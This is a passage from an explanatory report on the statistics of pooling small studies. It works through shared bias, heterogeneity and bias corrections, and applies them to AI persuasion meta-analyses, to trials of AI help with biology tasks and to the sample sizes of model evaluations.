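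Their warning applies most directly to a team that pools its own studies after seeing the results. They accept that the method is valid if the researchers preregistered every study, kept to the plan, and didn't let the results influence which studies to run or include. Few collections meet those conditions. Boesen and Gluud describe an analysis of tranexamic acid, a drug that controls surgical bleeding, in which 128 trials together showed a conclusive benefit. Only two of those trials had been registered in advance with a stated main outcome, and the results of those two were far from conclusive.

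### A bias that all the studies share

Studies can also share an unintended bias. If participants know whether they have the AI system, those without it may give up sooner, which would bias every trial with the same design.

An ordinary random-effects model doesn't allow for this. It treats the errors of different studies as independent, so they cancel out as studies accumulate. *Do small studies add up?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, illustrates the mistake with Albert Einstein's height. If enough people guess it, the standard formula treats their average as accurate to a thousandth of an inch and gives almost no weight to the height recorded in his passport. But the guessers never measured him, and they may all be wrong for the same reason.

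The essay's remedy is to add one bias term for the whole body of research. With the symbols used earlier for the random-effects model:

yᵢ = μ + b + uᵢ + eᵢ, where b ~ Normal(0, β²)

The shared bias b has no subscript because it is the same in every study. For k similar trials, the variance of the pooled estimate is:

β² + (τ² + s²)/k

Adding trials shrinks the second part but not the first. The next table uses trials of the same size as the toy trials, a tau of zero, and a shared bias with a standard deviation (β) of 5 points.

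| Trials | Standard error from chance (points) | Standard error with shared bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.0 |

For the five toy trials, the 95% interval widens from [2, 17] to [−3, 22] points, and the p-value rises from 0.01 to 0.12. Adding more trials like these cannot bring the standard error below 5 points, so even an unlimited number would be only as informative as one unbiased trial with about 150 people per group.

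The bias term matters most when a better study disagrees with many weaker ones. Suppose 100 toy-sized trials average 10 points, and an unbiased trial with a standard error of 3 points finds no difference. The inverse-variance average of all 101 trials is still 9.2 points. Allowing for a bias shared by the weaker trials, with a standard deviation of 5 points, lowers the combined estimate to 2.6 points.

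Readers who start with different priors will also keep disagreeing. After unlimited trials averaging 10 points, someone who was 95% sure that the effect was within 20 points of zero would estimate it at about 8 points. Someone who was 95% sure it was within 6 points of zero would estimate it at about 3 and attribute most of the result to bias.

β is hard to choose because a shared bias of 5 points would produce the same trial results as a real effect of 5 points. One option is to base it on how much past pooled estimates exceeded the replicated effects. On the line that Lewis and colleagues fitted, a pooled effect of 0.39 standard deviations exceeds the replicated effect by about 0.26. In the toy trials that would be roughly 8 or 9 points, nearly the whole estimated effect. Psychology had strong selection for significant results, so this is probably too pessimistic for a group of non-significant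 trials that the researchers reported in full.

The essay's author warns that the priors are invented and that the model won't suit every case. A normal distribution also poorly describes a flaw that is either fatal or absent, such as fraud. For such cases, a commenter suggests a mixture of two models, one that trusts the suspect studies and one that disregards them. Better data then shift the probability towards one model or the other.

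### Effects that differ between settings

Pooling can fail even without bias, because an average can be correct for the settings it came from and wrong for a new one. *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* found that large and small trials usually gave compatible results, and looked for explanations of 15 disagreements. Five involved different rates of illness or death in the control groups, four involved differences in how the trials were run, and one pointed to publication bias.

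Variation between settings also makes a single large trial less trustworthy, which favours pooling. *Obtaining evidence by a single well-powered trial or several modestly powered trials* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm) compared the two approaches for a treatment whose effect varies between settings but averages zero. Even slight variation raised the false-positive rate of a single well-powered trial to more than ten times its nominal level, whereas a random-effects analysis of several smaller trials stayed at the nominal level. Staying at that level depends on a good estimate of the variation, which five trials rarely provide.

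When IntHout and colleagues added selective publication, both approaches made more errors, but the series of trials still tended to make fewer. This is compatible with the Data Colada result, though it sounds like the opposite, because variation between settings averages out across trials while the bias from selective analysis builds up. The table below divides the same 500 people in two ways and gives the chance of a significant result in favour of an AI that is useless on average.

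| What goes wrong | One trial, 250 per group | Five pooled trials, 50 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The true effect varies, with a tau of 5 points | 13% | 5%, or 2.5% if the analysis allows for a tau of 5 |
| Each team reports the better of two unrelated outcomes | 5% | 20% |

The 13% counts as an error only when somebody applies the result outside the trial's own setting.

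How much an effect varies depends partly on the study materials. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment on how people learn categories, in which the original study found an effect of 1.49 standard deviations and the first replication found 0.17. Over four more replications, the researchers removed small differences from the original method, such as how varied the examples were, and the last replication found 0.71. So much of the gap between meta-analyses and replications could reflect real differences in the effects being measured.

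By contrast, *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 meta-analyses from 13 replication projects and found no significant variation between laboratories in 48 of them. The laboratories made only minor changes to the population and setting. But a test for variation can miss it, just as a small trial can miss an effect. And results from laboratories that use identical materials can't show what happens when the materials change, as they do between uplift trials with different tasks.

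### Can an analyst correct the bias afterwards?

Most corrections start from a funnel plot, which shows each study's effect against its standard error. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so without bias the points form a symmetrical funnel. If small unfavourable studies are missing, one corner is empty. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry. Trim-and-fill adds mirror images of the extreme studies to restore symmetry, then recalculates the average. PET fits a line through the points and extends it to a standard error of zero to estimate the effect in an infinitely large study.

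These methods need many studies of different sizes. Applied to the toy trials, PET estimates that AI reduces the success rate by about 170 percentage points, which is impossible, and Egger's test indicates strong asymmetry (p < 0.001). Both results arise because the standard error of a success rate grows as the rate approaches 50%, not because studies are missing. The trials with more successes therefore have slightly larger standard errors, and a line fitted to such tiny differences has a huge slope.

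Even with suitable data, PET can overcorrect. *Beyond Carter et al. (2019)* (2025), a series of simulations on the psychology blog Replication Index, includes one with selective analysis and small samples in which PET estimated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations as −0.4. Another part of the series reports that with the larger samples of an earlier study, selective analysis lowered the estimates of all the correction methods by only 0.1 to 0.2. A correction designed for unpublished studies can therefore hide a real effect when the problem is selective analysis.

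Selection models use p-values instead. They estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, along with the average effect and its variation, and give extra weight to the kind of study that is probably missing. Lewis and colleagues note that these models need a large number of studies. The toy trials would provide no significant results to compare with the nonsignificant ones.

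Kvarven and colleagues tried three bias corrections on their 15 meta-analyses and concluded that the corrections were inadequate, because none made much difference to the gap. Lewis and colleagues reply that this conclusion assumes bias caused the gap. If the original studies and the replications measured different effects, a correction that left the gap in place might have been working properly.

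Robust Bayesian meta-analysis combines several corrections for publication bias instead of relying on one. It fits many models, which differ in whether they include an effect, variation between studies, and various kinds of publication bias. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that predicted the data better.

A much simpler version illustrates the idea by replacing the detailed model of publication with a shared bias. Suppose the AI effect is either zero or has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the shared bias is either zero or has a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose also that the four resulting explanations of the toy trials' average are equally likely.

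| Explanation | Probability before the data | Probability after the data |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, no bias | 25% | 6% |
| No effect, shared bias | 25% | 26% |
| Effect, no bias | 25% | 34% |
| Effect and shared bias | 25% | 34% |

The probability of an effect is 68%, compared with 86% for a reader who starts at 50% and rules out bias. The five trials make pure chance unlikely but provide little evidence to distinguish an effect from a bias. Model averaging includes that uncertainty in the estimate but can't remove it with so few studies, and the estimate still depends on the priors.

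### AI persuasion, and pooling across generations of models

Research on whether AI is more persuasive than humans has many of these problems. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 effect estimates. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (interval −0.05 to 0.09, p = 0.53).

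Hölbling and colleagues estimate that real differences between studies account for 76% of the spread in results, so the narrow interval does not show that humans and AI are equally persuasive. A rough calculation from their figures gives a tau of about 0.1 and a 95% prediction interval from about −0.2 to +0.3. That range includes settings where humans would be clearly more persuasive and settings where AI would be.

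The checks for publication bias conflicted. Egger's test had a p-value of 0.018, a sign that small studies gave different results from large ones, but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues took this to suggest a low risk of publication bias. With only 12 estimates from such different experiments, neither check is conclusive.

Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain why results differed between studies. No single factor was significant, but a model that combined the type of AI, the style of conversation and the topic explained 82% of the variation. That model fits six coefficients to 12 estimates, and it implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than the GPT-4 models that replaced them. They warn that it may be overfitted, meaning it may describe chance patterns in these particular studies.

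The studies covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 40% of the participants were in experiments with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and nearly half were in two experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in date order, the early ones suggested that AI was somewhat less persuasive than humans, and the later ones moved the average difference to about zero. The newer studies also used more back-and-forth conversation, so better models may not fully explain the change.

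By June 2026 the findings had changed again. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The earlier average could still be right for the models and settings it covered, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict how persuasive the next generation of models would be.

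A random-effects average ignores the order of successive AI models. Suppose the five toy trials tested five generations of a model, from oldest to newest. The pooled effect of 9.8 points would then be close to the third generation's effect. A straight line fitted to the results rises by 3.2 points per generation and predicts a benefit of about 20 points for the sixth, with a 95% interval for the true effect of 2 to 37 points.

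The data can't show which summary is right. The p-value for the trend is 0.24, so chance could easily have produced the rise, and the interval for the sixth generation assumes that progress is linear. But pooling the trials because the trend isn't significant repeats the mistake that pooling is supposed to prevent, which is treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. A constant effect is also an assumption, and it may be less plausible than linear progress for a system that its developers are trying to improve.

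Including an older model in each new trial would help resolve this. If people do better with the new model than with the old one under the same conditions, differences in task, participants and grading can't explain the gap. More trials of only old models won't resolve it, because they only make the average for those models more precise.

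## What do the trials of AI help with biology tasks show under each reading?

Six of the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were about biology, the most common subject. Five published studies, two from 2024 and three from 2025 and 2026, show how the two readings work on real data. Only one of the five reported a clearly significant effect, and its participants worked on computers, not in a laboratory.

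### Two studies of written plans

In January 2024 the research institute RAND published a red-team study, in which participants play the attackers. According to Walsh's (2024) account of the design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, fifteen teams of three people each planned a biological attack under one of four scenarios. All the teams had the internet, and in each scenario two teams also had chatbots, each a different one. Experts scored the plans. RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without AI, and none of the plans seemed likely to succeed.

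RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thinks this may be overstated because the study only covered planning. The study was also far too small to support a claim of no effect. With four teams on each side, a difference in average scores would have to be about 1.7 standard deviations to be significant. Partway through, RAND added a team very experienced with language models, whose average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND took this to suggest that the choice of team members mattered more than access to AI. If teams differ that much, comparing a handful of them can't isolate the effect of a chatbot.

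OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had more participants, and they worked alone. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone answered five research questions in writing, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

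With GPT-4, average accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Average completeness was 0.82 points higher for the experts and 0.41 points higher for the students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was significant, but still interpreted them as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

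The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their knowledge, the different model or chance.

### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

OpenAI compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures for each of five tasks in each of the two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.001 here and reduces the chance of any false positive to about 5%.

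The correction makes real effects much harder to detect. Each comparison had about 25 people per group. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a one-sided test would detect it 54% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only 8% of the time at 0.001. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as accuracy and completeness probably are here, because an answer that includes more of the key steps will often include more of the details too.

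OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons. It doesn't specify whether this applies to the experts, the students or both groups together.

Total accuracy is already a pooled result, because it combines each person's scores on the five tasks. It can therefore be significant even when the result for each task is not. If the five scores had a correlation of 0.3, for example, their average would vary about a third less from person to person than a single score, so the same difference would be 1.5 times as many standard errors from zero.

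Walsh reports that critics objected mainly to the correction because it changed what counted as a significant result. He adds that without the correction, the study would have identified GPT-4 as a potential aid to people who want to create biological threats. This claim goes a little further than the footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

The critics have a good argument. The main question was whether GPT-4 makes people's answers more accurate. OpenAI also measured how long people took, but that is little reason to require stronger evidence of an effect on accuracy. A developer also has an interest in finding that its model is safe, so readers may reasonably distrust a choice that makes harm harder to detect.

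OpenAI's choice is defensible too. Unless it chose total accuracy as the main outcome before seeing the results, the test in the footnote is one of several it could have highlighted. The totals alone allow ten tests, one for each of five measures in two groups, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. OpenAI also published the effect sizes, the raw data and the footnote, so anyone who disagreed with the correction could reach a different conclusion. It also argued that significance tests are poorly suited to this problem because they limit false alarms more than misses.

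Naming total accuracy as the main outcome in advance would have avoided most of the dispute. The other measures could then have been tested against a separate significance threshold, corrected for multiple comparisons.

A reader who pools the results doesn't need to decide which of the 50 comparisons were significant. But pooling wouldn't necessarily make the evidence look stronger. Suppose the experts' difference in total accuracy was just significant in a one-sided test at 0.05, and the students' scores were equally noisy. The average gain over both groups would be about 0.57 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.06, so adding the students would make a significant result non-significant.

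### The Los Alamos pilot

The next study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempt a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

The table counts success in three ways and gives one-sided p-values. The last column gives the probability that AI improves the success rate, for a reader who initially considered every success rate equally likely in each group.

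| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | p-value | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 | 88% |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 | 73% |
| Final test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 | 72% |

All three outcomes favour AI, but they come from the same ten people, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. The first looks the strongest, but a reader who chose it after seeing the results would overstate the evidence.

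The pilot had little chance of reaching significance. With one success in the group without AI, all five people with AI would have had to succeed for a two-sided p-value below 0.05. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 14% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The Los Alamos team concluded that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies. They argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail where participants go wrong and how they use the AI. This can produce useful findings. In an earlier version of the study, for example, the AI kept telling participants to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

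But close observation of five people can't show whether AI made them more successful or they would have done better anyway. Large differences between people are a reason to recruit more of them, and the Los Alamos team agrees that a bigger study is more informative. Their proposal works better as an addition to a trial than as a substitute for one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks. The tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six people had only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google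 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers preregistered the trial, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Task | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
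|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

Someone who counts significant results would find none among this trial's six. One-sided p-values tend to be high when the AI group does only slightly worse, so the p-value of 0.76 for the primary outcome isn't evidence that AI hurts.

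Cell culture comes closest to the threshold, and whether it passes depends on which participants are included. When Hong and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025 (0.05 two-sided). Unlike OpenAI, they did not correct for testing several tasks, because they considered each task to reflect a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary tasks would have lowered the threshold to 0.0125, and this result would not have passed.

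People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02). This comparison was one of several exploratory comparisons of speed, so it deserves less weight than a primary outcome with the same p-value.

### Why 153 people were not enough

The researchers had expected 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power to detect this difference. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted lower rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it.

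The calculation had assumed that 58.5% of people without AI would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. As a result, only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants could change the result.

With five successes in the group without AI, the AI group would have needed at least 13, or about 2.6 times the success rate, for a significant result. Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the low success rates they observed, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. A trial would need nearly 1,200 people per group to have 80% power to detect a smaller effect, such as AI raising the completion rate by a factor of 1.4, from 6.6% to about 9.3%.

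Even so, the primary result is evidence against a large effect. Suppose a reader's best guess was the forecasters' ratio of about 2.25, and the reader was 95% sure that the true ratio was between 0.85 and 6. Four successes with AI against five without would lower the best guess to about 1.5, with a range from 0.7 to 3.2. This reader would still think that AI probably helps, but by much less than before.

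### Combining the five tasks

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted models that used the results of all five. The model they chose works roughly like this, for person i and task j:

log-odds of success = aⱼ + sᵢ + dⱼ × AIᵢ, where dⱼ ~ Normal(d, τ²)

Here aⱼ is how easy the task is, sᵢ is the person's skill, and AIᵢ is 1 for someone with AI and 0 for someone without. The effect of AI on each task, dⱼ, varies around an average, d. Partial pooling moves uncertain estimates, such as the one for cloning, towards that average.

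For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. This is a prediction for a new task and new people, so the interval includes variation between tasks. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helps.

That second estimate favours AI even though slightly fewer people completed the core tasks with it. The two figures are compatible because nine successes provide very little information, so the estimate depends mostly on how people did at each task.

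Hong and colleagues chose this model from four candidates by testing how well each predicted data left out of the fit. On the scale they used, higher scores are better:

| Model | Differences in skill between people | Partial pooling across tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | −364.9 |
| 2 | No | Yes | −362.7 |
| 3 | Yes | No | −310.8 |
| 4 (chosen) | Yes | Yes | −309.0 |

Allowing for differences in skill greatly improved the predictions. Partial pooling improved them by only about two points, so the data provide little evidence on how similar AI's effects are across tasks. The case for using results from some tasks to inform estimates for others depends mostly on the judgement that the tasks are alike. All four models gave broadly similar pooled estimates, but their estimates for individual tasks differed.

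### What limits the combined result

The five tasks are not five independent trials, because the same people did all of them.

A simpler calculation, an inverse-variance average that treats the five tasks as separate trials, puts the odds of success with AI at 1.40 times the odds without it, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.03 and a two-sided p-value of 0.08. But people who did well at one task tended to do well at others. The published success rates imply a correlation of about 0.3 between cell culture and virus production. If every pair of tasks had that correlation, the interval would widen to 0.81 to 2.42 and the p-value would rise to 0.23. Hong and colleagues' model accounts for part of this correlation by giving each person a skill level.

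Some tasks also depended on others. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so any help with cell culture gave more people a chance to produce virus. Of those who succeeded at cell culture, about 26% with AI and 21% without went on to produce virus. The rate with AI was 1.23 times the rate without it, compared with 1.54 times among all participants. The rest of the apparent benefit comes from more AI users getting past cell culture. A model that treats the two as separate tasks counts some of the benefit twice.

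Comparing only people who passed the first task can also mislead, because randomisation made the original groups similar but doesn't guarantee that the people who passed are similar. If AI helped weaker participants pass cell culture, the AI group would have more of them attempting virus production, which would make AI look less helpful for that task than it is.

Hong and colleagues decided to combine the tasks after the planned analysis had produced no significant result. Vosgerau and colleagues' warning about pooling one's own studies after the fact applies only partly here, because Hong and colleagues included every task, even the one where the AI group did worse, and published the alternative models. They could still have chosen other outcomes or ways of combining them, so the 85.5% is more useful for planning the next trial than for settling the question.

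Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. A sign test that treated the steps as independent would give a p-value of about 0.00001. That would be badly misleading, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. The researchers instead compared how far people got, using a separate model for each task. The probability that AI users got further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. This comparison uses information that a final pass or fail leaves out, but a group can get further without succeeding more often. In molecular cloning, AI users were ahead at every step except the last.

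### How one dataset supports three conclusions

Readers have concluded from this trial that AI had no significant effect, that it probably had a modest benefit, and that a very large benefit is unlikely. All three conclusions can be right because they answer different questions.

"No significant effect" refers to the result of the preregistered test of the core tasks. One group had four successes and the other had five, which is compatible with AI help having no effect, greatly reducing the success rate, or more than doubling it.

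"Probably a modest benefit" comes from the model of all five tasks. A bell curve on the logarithmic scale, fitted to its 95% interval, divides the probability roughly as follows:

| True risk ratio for a typical task | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Below 1 (AI hurts) | 15% |
| 1 to 2 | 72% |
| 2 to 2.6 | 11% |
| Above 2.6 | 2.5% |

So AI probably helps people with such a task, and if it does, the benefit is probably less than a doubling. But there is also a 15% chance that AI makes people worse at the task, which a summary that mentions only "a modest benefit" leaves out.

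"Effects above 2.6 times are unlikely" refers to the upper end of the same interval. The ordinary confidence interval for the core tasks happens to end at 2.62 too, so the evidence against a very large effect on those tasks doesn't depend on the later model, although the evidence for a modest benefit does.

The limit of 2.6 needs careful interpretation because the largest possible risk ratio depends on how hard the task is without AI. In cell culture, 55% succeeded without AI, so the ratio would be only 1.8 even if everyone succeeded with it. If one novice in a thousand could do a task unaided, AI could multiply the success rate by ten and 99% of novices would still fail. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better tools and more experienced users could all change the effect.

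### Novices on computer-based tasks

Another study published in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, found a much larger effect. It compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including difficult exam-style questions and programming problems. People could use several models and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it.

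Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the accuracy figures imply an accuracy ratio of about 3.5. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so it is more comparable to the 3.5 than to the 4.16.

This result shows an effect under both readings. The interval is far from 1, and the AI users scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology problem for which people received the key scientific paper at the start, where they scored 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper provided much of the help that AI would otherwise have given.

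The design is weaker than the size of the result suggests. Of the 57 participants, 47 worked on programming tasks, most of whom completed just one, with or without AI. The other ten answered questions from the remaining six sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternating cancels out differences in ability, but the evidence from those six sets still comes from ten people, however many questions they answered. Participants also found some of the questions online.

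These weaknesses probably can't account for an effect this large. Whether the effect carries over to laboratory work matters more. On most of the sets, the best model working alone scored higher than novices using AI, so a novice could do well by copying an answer. Copying is impossible when the task is to keep cells alive. The two February studies used similar models, but their results differ by more than chance would explain. Comparing the odds ratio of 1.40 from the simple average of the laboratory tasks with Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 gives a p-value of about 0.003. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that the benefit may depend on how much the user already knows.

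### Could these trials be pooled?

The five studies differ in almost everything that matters for an average:

| Study | Participants | AI | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (2024) | 15 teams of three | Two unnamed chatbots | Plan an attack | No significant difference in scores |
| OpenAI (2024) | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4, in two versions | Written answers | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10 |
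| Los Alamos pilot (2025) | 10 novices | o1 | One laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 with AI, 1 of 5 without, on the first attempt |
| Hong and colleagues (2026) | 153 novices | Several mid-2025 models | Five laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without, for the core tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 57 novices | Several 2025 models | Computer-based tasks | Accuracy from about 5% to over 17% |

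If OpenAI's correction stands, one of the five studies had a significant result. That count is useless as a summary because four of the studies had little power to detect moderate effects and the fifth measured something different.

Combining p-values wouldn't help much either. Applying Fisher's method to the Los Alamos first attempts, Hong and colleagues' primary outcome and Zhang and colleagues' overall result gives a combined p-value below one in a million, but almost all of that evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' study.

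The random-effects average of the two 2026 studies' odds ratios is about 2.4, but it mixes laboratory work with answering questions and doesn't estimate AI's effect on either. Because there are only two studies and they disagree, the Hartung-Knapp interval runs from about 0.002 to 2,400. To learn about AI in laboratories, it is better to leave the computer-based study out of the average and use it as evidence about a different step.

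The two laboratory studies are the best candidates for pooling, since both compared novices who had only the internet with novices who also had AI. But the Los Alamos pilot is so small that it would get about 4% of the weight. Adding it would raise the odds ratio from the larger trial's 1.40 to 1.48 using first-attempt results, or to 1.43 using confirmed successes. The choice of outcome matters less here than in the pilot alone because the larger trial gets nearly all the weight.

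More laboratory trials would make pooling worthwhile if they had something in common. Paskov and colleagues collected solutions from researchers, including shared libraries of tasks, agreed rules for the group without AI and fixed versions of models. Shared tasks would give the studies a common outcome. Agreed rules would settle questions such as whether people without AI may ask for help on a forum, which Hong and colleagues prohibited. Fixed versions would keep older models available for comparison in new trials.

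The trials would also have to report results that others can combine. For each task, they would need to give the number of people assigned to each group, the number who attempted the task and the number who succeeded. When the same people do several tasks, analysts also need each person's results, or at least the correlations between tasks, to allow for the overlap. The Los Alamos team published a table of every participant's results for each day. If trials also recorded the furthest step each person reached, as Hong and colleagues did, analysts could compare them even when hardly anyone finishes.

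Reports should name the models and say how much practice participants had with them and whether the models' safeguards were on. Researchers should also specify the primary outcome and any planned pooling before they know the results. OpenAI's scores are harder to use because its grading rules are secret, for good reason, so another team can't tell whether a gain of 0.88 points on its own scale would mean the same as it does on OpenAI's.

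Secrecy can also bias the published evidence. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. If researchers withhold mainly the studies in which AI helped most, the average effect in the published trials will be too low. This is the opposite of the usual publication bias, and methods for finding missing null results would not detect it. Developers could reduce this bias by publishing the group sizes and success rates of withheld trials without describing the tasks.

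## How do these methods work for tests run on the models themselves?

In a trial with people, the sample size is the number of people. In a test on a model, it depends on how many prompts or tasks the tester uses, how many outputs they collect for each one, and how many times someone grades each output. A test with 1,000 outputs could have used 1,000 different prompts, or 20 prompts run 50 times each. Repeating a prompt can't replace adding new ones, but a tester can calculate how much the repeats add.

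### Why repeated outputs add little

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set of questions. The score then estimates the model's average performance over the whole set. If the tester asks n questions and collects K answers to each, the variance of the average score is:

(V + W/K) / n

V is the variance from differences in difficulty between questions, and W is the average variance between answers to the same question. Collecting more answers per question reduces only W's contribution to the total variance. In one of Miller's examples, answers are either right or wrong, and the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the total variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but more answers can never cut it by more than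 two thirds.

Survey statisticians describe the same problem with a formula called the design effect. Let ρ be the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference to the result and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. With n prompts and m outputs from each:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = nm / design effect

With 20 prompts, 50 outputs per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 1,000 outputs carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The table shows other designs that take the same effort.

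| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 77 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If 200 of the 1,000 outputs from 20 prompts were harmful, a tester who treated the outputs as independent would report a rate of 20% with an interval from about 17.5% to 22.5%. With an effective sample size of 39, the interval runs from about 7% to 33%.

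Each repeat still helps if the question is only how the model responds to these 20 prompts. Repeats can also reveal that a prompt which usually gets a safe answer sometimes gets a dangerous one.

Testers sometimes avoid asking each question several times by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Lowering the temperature makes each answer repeatable, but it can change the behaviour under study by turning a question the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. In one of his examples, this triples the variance between questions.

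### Prompts that share a source

Different prompts can also overlap, since many test sets contain several questions about one passage or many rewordings of one request. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by adding the correlations between questions in the same group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, so the test gave about as precise an estimate as roughly 1,000 independent questions would. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction was only 10%, so a tester can't guess the size of the correction from a test's format.

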